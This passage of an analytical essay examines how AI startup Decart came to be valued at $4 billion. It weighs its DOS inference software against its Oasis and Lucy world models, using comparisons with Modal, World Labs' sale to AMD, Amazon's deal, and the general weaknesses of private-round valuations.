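These prices are not independent of Decart's either. World Labs lists Radical Ventures, Nvidia and Adobe among its investors, and all three, or their venture arms, bought shares in Decart. When the same firms help set the price of two companies, similar prices partly reflect those firms' consistency and add little evidence that other investors would have agreed.

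### Decart as a software company

Modal is the only one of these companies to have published both its valuation and its revenue. It rents out computing power on graphics chips, which AI companies use to train and run their models. Investors valued it at $15.75 billion, just under 16 times its revenue of more than $1 billion a year (Stanciuc, 2026, *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*).

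That multiple seems to have been fairly steady. Modal raised money at a valuation of $4.65 billion in May, and its chief executive says usage has tripled since then. If revenue tripled too, it was running at about $333 million a year in May, and the valuation was about 14 times revenue. That would mean Modal's valuation rose to 3.4 times its May level mainly because the business grew.

If investors had valued Decart's revenue the same way, the valuation would have depended almost entirely on a number that Decart has not published.

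| Decart's yearly revenue, if it was | Value at Modal's multiple | Remainder of $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| $100 million | $1.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| $200 million | $3.15 billion | $0.85 billion |
| $254 million | $4 billion | nothing |

If Decart had $50 million in revenue, Modal's ratio of price to revenue would account for only a fifth of Decart's price, and the video models would be the obvious explanation for the rest. If Decart had $254 million, that ratio would account for the whole price, even if the video models were worthless. This calculation treats all of Decart's revenue as software revenue, although some came from the video models.

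Modal's multiple is also an imperfect guide to the value of software licences. Modal gets its computing from more than 20 cloud providers, so a good part of what its customers pay goes to them. Decart can license the same program to another customer at little extra cost. Suppose Modal keeps 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for computing, and Decart keeps 80 cents of each dollar in licence fees. A dollar of Decart's revenue would then be worth twice as much, and $127 million a year in revenue would justify the whole $4 billion.

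Growth, however, probably favors Modal, whose business had grown more than 15-fold in a year, a rate few companies can match. About $300 million of its revenue comes from Sandboxes, isolated environments in which AI agents run the code they write, and Decart sells nothing similar. Modal's technology also reduces a different kind of waste by finding spare chips across many clouds, whereas Decart's DOS gets more work out of a chip that is already running.

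The timing of Decart's valuations suggests that world models explain its price. By August 2025 the company had reached more than three-quarters of its May 2026 valuation, though its software revenue was too small to justify the price. According to Huxiu, Leitersdorf described DOS in December 2024 as a "cash cow", a side project that paid for the work on world models. Investors who mainly wanted the side project could probably have found a cheaper way to invest in efficient computing.

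By May 2026, DOS had become more prominent. Decart launched a new version of it on the day of the announcement, and Radical Ventures called its essay on the investment *The World Model Infrastructure Layer*, a title that covers both businesses. The businesses also supported each other, so an investor might reasonably have paid for the combination without valuing each one separately.

The video models most likely accounted for most of Decart's price in August 2025, with software making up a growing share by May 2026. If it were confirmed that Decart's revenue had reached $200 million by May, that would be a strong reason to prefer software as the main explanation. Revenue would have had to roughly quadruple from $50 million in nine months, which is fast but well short of Modal's growth.

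### The case that Oasis was worth little

Huxiu argues that Amazon bought almost everything of value in Decart and left out the world model, which had seemed most likely to raise the company's price.

The argument depends on the difference between two kinds of world model. An explicit model, such as those of World Labs and Decart, produces a scene that people can see. A latent model compresses the scene into a small set of numbers and predicts how they will change, without drawing anything. To help a robot catch a falling cup, for example, a latent model might track the cup's position and speed but ignore the pattern on it. AMI Labs, founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, takes this approach.

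World Labs had tried most of the ways to make money from explicit models. In late 2025 it released Marble, a product for games, film effects and virtual reality. In July 2026 it bought SceniX, a robot simulation company, and in September it introduced Atlas. It then sold itself to AMD for $8.2 billion. Huxiu contends that this price became a reference point for valuing all explicit models. Decart's founders would have had to lower their expectations for Oasis, and Amazon happened to be offering a high price for DOS. On this account, investors had overvalued explicit world models, not world models in general.

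The $8.2 billion sale price doesn't support that conclusion well. Even if it marked a ceiling for explicit world models, it was about twice Decart's valuation in May. The sale looks disappointing only when compared with much larger hopes, such as Leitersdorf's wish to build a trillion-dollar company.

According to the same unnamed person, Amazon took neither Oasis nor Lucy, even though Lucy had business customers, including Amazon. Oasis 3 was still a preview with no published revenue. Huxiu's reading would be much more convincing if Amazon had taken Lucy and rejected Oasis.

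AMD's motives also make it hard to judge the value of world models from World Labs' price. *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* (Gibson, 2026) describes the deal as a way to bring in researchers who would help AMD design hardware, software and systems around the needs of new models. Fei-Fei Li, the World Labs co-founder who became AMD's chief scientist, said of the sale that AI was "hobbled in efficiency" (Dina, 2026, *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'*). In August, AMD had also announced that it was buying Taalas, which makes specialised inference chips. A chipmaker may value a world-model laboratory largely because its researchers know what future chips will have to do.

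AMD also believed in the product. In March, AMD's *Investing in World Labs* (2026) argued that the hard part of AI was now understanding space rather than generating words and pixels, and predicted that the most important systems of the next decade would work with 3D environments. Unlike Amazon, AMD bought the models along with the people who made them. Its purchase therefore suggests, if anything, that explicit models have value, though nobody outside AMD knows how it divided the $8.2 billion between the models and the team.

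### Amazon's own reasons

Amazon has reason to pay more for DOS than other buyers would. Its chip business brings in more than $25 billion a year, so software that raised those sales by 5% would add $1.25 billion annually. Before any costs, six years of those extra sales would equal the reported price. A chipmaker with sales of $500 million would gain only $25 million a year from the same improvement. The price Amazon paid for DOS depends heavily on Amazon's size, so it is a poor guide to what Lucy or Oasis would be worth to a games company or a carmaker.

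Amazon also had less need to own the models, because it could keep selling them to its cloud customers under a licence. Even so, their omission from the deal is some evidence that they had limited value. Amazon knew from selling Lucy how much demand there was for it. Decart was about to lose the engineers who maintained Lucy and Oasis, so it had good reason to accept a modest extra payment for both. The companies apparently did not agree on such a payment, which suggests that Amazon thought owning the models would bring it little beyond what a licence could provide, or that the legal risks outweighed the benefit.

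The founders' acceptance of Amazon's offer suggests that they valued the whole company at less than the offer plus whatever they expected to be left over, but it does not show how they divided that value between DOS and the models. If they thought an independent Decart would be worth $6 billion, for example, they would have gained by accepting $7.5 billion whether they valued DOS and the models at $3 billion each or DOS at $5 billion and the models at $1 billion.

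### Whether investors kept backing world models

Huxiu points out that investors were still funding world models. World Labs and AMI Labs each raised about $1 billion in the first half of 2026. In the second half, two young companies, General Intuition and Embo, each announced more than $100 million in funding.

This comparison is a weaker answer to the narrower claim about explicit models. AMI Labs uses the latent approach, so its round does not help the case for Oasis. World Labs raised its money several months before selling itself. General Intuition trains agents that act in space and time, and those agents could succeed even if nobody paid for generated video. Emulate is the most relevant example because of its founders' background in Genie, but its investors had not agreed on terms when the talks became public.

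Timing limits all of this evidence. The talks with Emulate became public 11 days before AMD announced its purchase and more than two months before Amazon announced its own, so they show how investors regarded explicit world models before either deal. A large round for a company like Emulate in 2027, at a price its investors confirmed, would be a much better test of whether Amazon's decision had changed investors' minds.

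### Why private valuations are weak evidence

On a stock exchange, investors who think a company is overpriced can sell its shares or bet against them, which lowers the price. In a private round, doubtful investors decline to take part. Suppose five funds value a start-up at $1 billion, $2 billion, $2.5 billion, $3 billion and $4 billion. The average is $2.5 billion, but the company will take money from the fund that offered $4 billion, and the news will report that figure. The gap between the average and the highest valuation is likely to be widest for a new technology such as world models, about which informed people disagree most.

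Investors in a funding round also buy only a small part of the company. Decart's May investors spent $300 million at a $4 billion valuation, and nobody had offered to buy the whole company at that price. Later bids for the whole company were all higher, but each bidder wanted Decart for its own purposes.

Special share terms can raise a headline valuation much further. For example, a start-up that is equally likely to sell for $6 billion or $1 billion is worth $3.5 billion on average. An investor who puts $300 million into ordinary shares needs about 8.6% of the company to break even on average, which implies a valuation of $3.5 billion. With a liquidation preference, which gives the investor the right to be repaid before other shareholders, 5% is enough. The investor gets $300 million from a $6 billion sale because that is 5% of the price, and $300 million from a $1 billion sale because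 of the preference. But $300 million for 5% implies a valuation of $6 billion. Real investors want a profit and would not go that far, but different contracts can give two companies with the same prospects very different headline valuations. Start-ups rarely publish these terms, and Decart did not.

AMD paid for World Labs in shares, so a 10% fall in AMD's share price would have cut the value of the payment by $820 million. Investors can have motives other than the return on their shares. Nvidia, for example, backed both World Labs and Decart and sells chips to their industry, which is the basis of the complaints about circular financing.

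Companies also choose what to reveal. Modal published its revenue after it had passed $1 billion, a figure that made the new valuation look reasonable. A company with slow sales would more likely announce only the amount raised, or wait. The known multiples therefore come disproportionately from companies that are doing well, so applying Modal's multiple to Decart may make Decart look stronger than it is.

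Secrecy is especially common among world-model companies. At a conference in September, Michael Rabbat of AMI Labs said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss its product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article. The summary attributes the secrecy to a wish not to attract competitors. That is a sensible reason for a young company, but outsiders cannot tell whether such a company has a promising plan or no plan.

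Decart's silence about its revenue is also ambiguous. A company with $250 million in yearly sales would usually want investors and customers to know, so the silence is weak evidence that Decart's sales are lower. But if most of its revenue came from one or two cloud providers, publishing the total could have revealed what they paid, and their contracts may have forbidden that.
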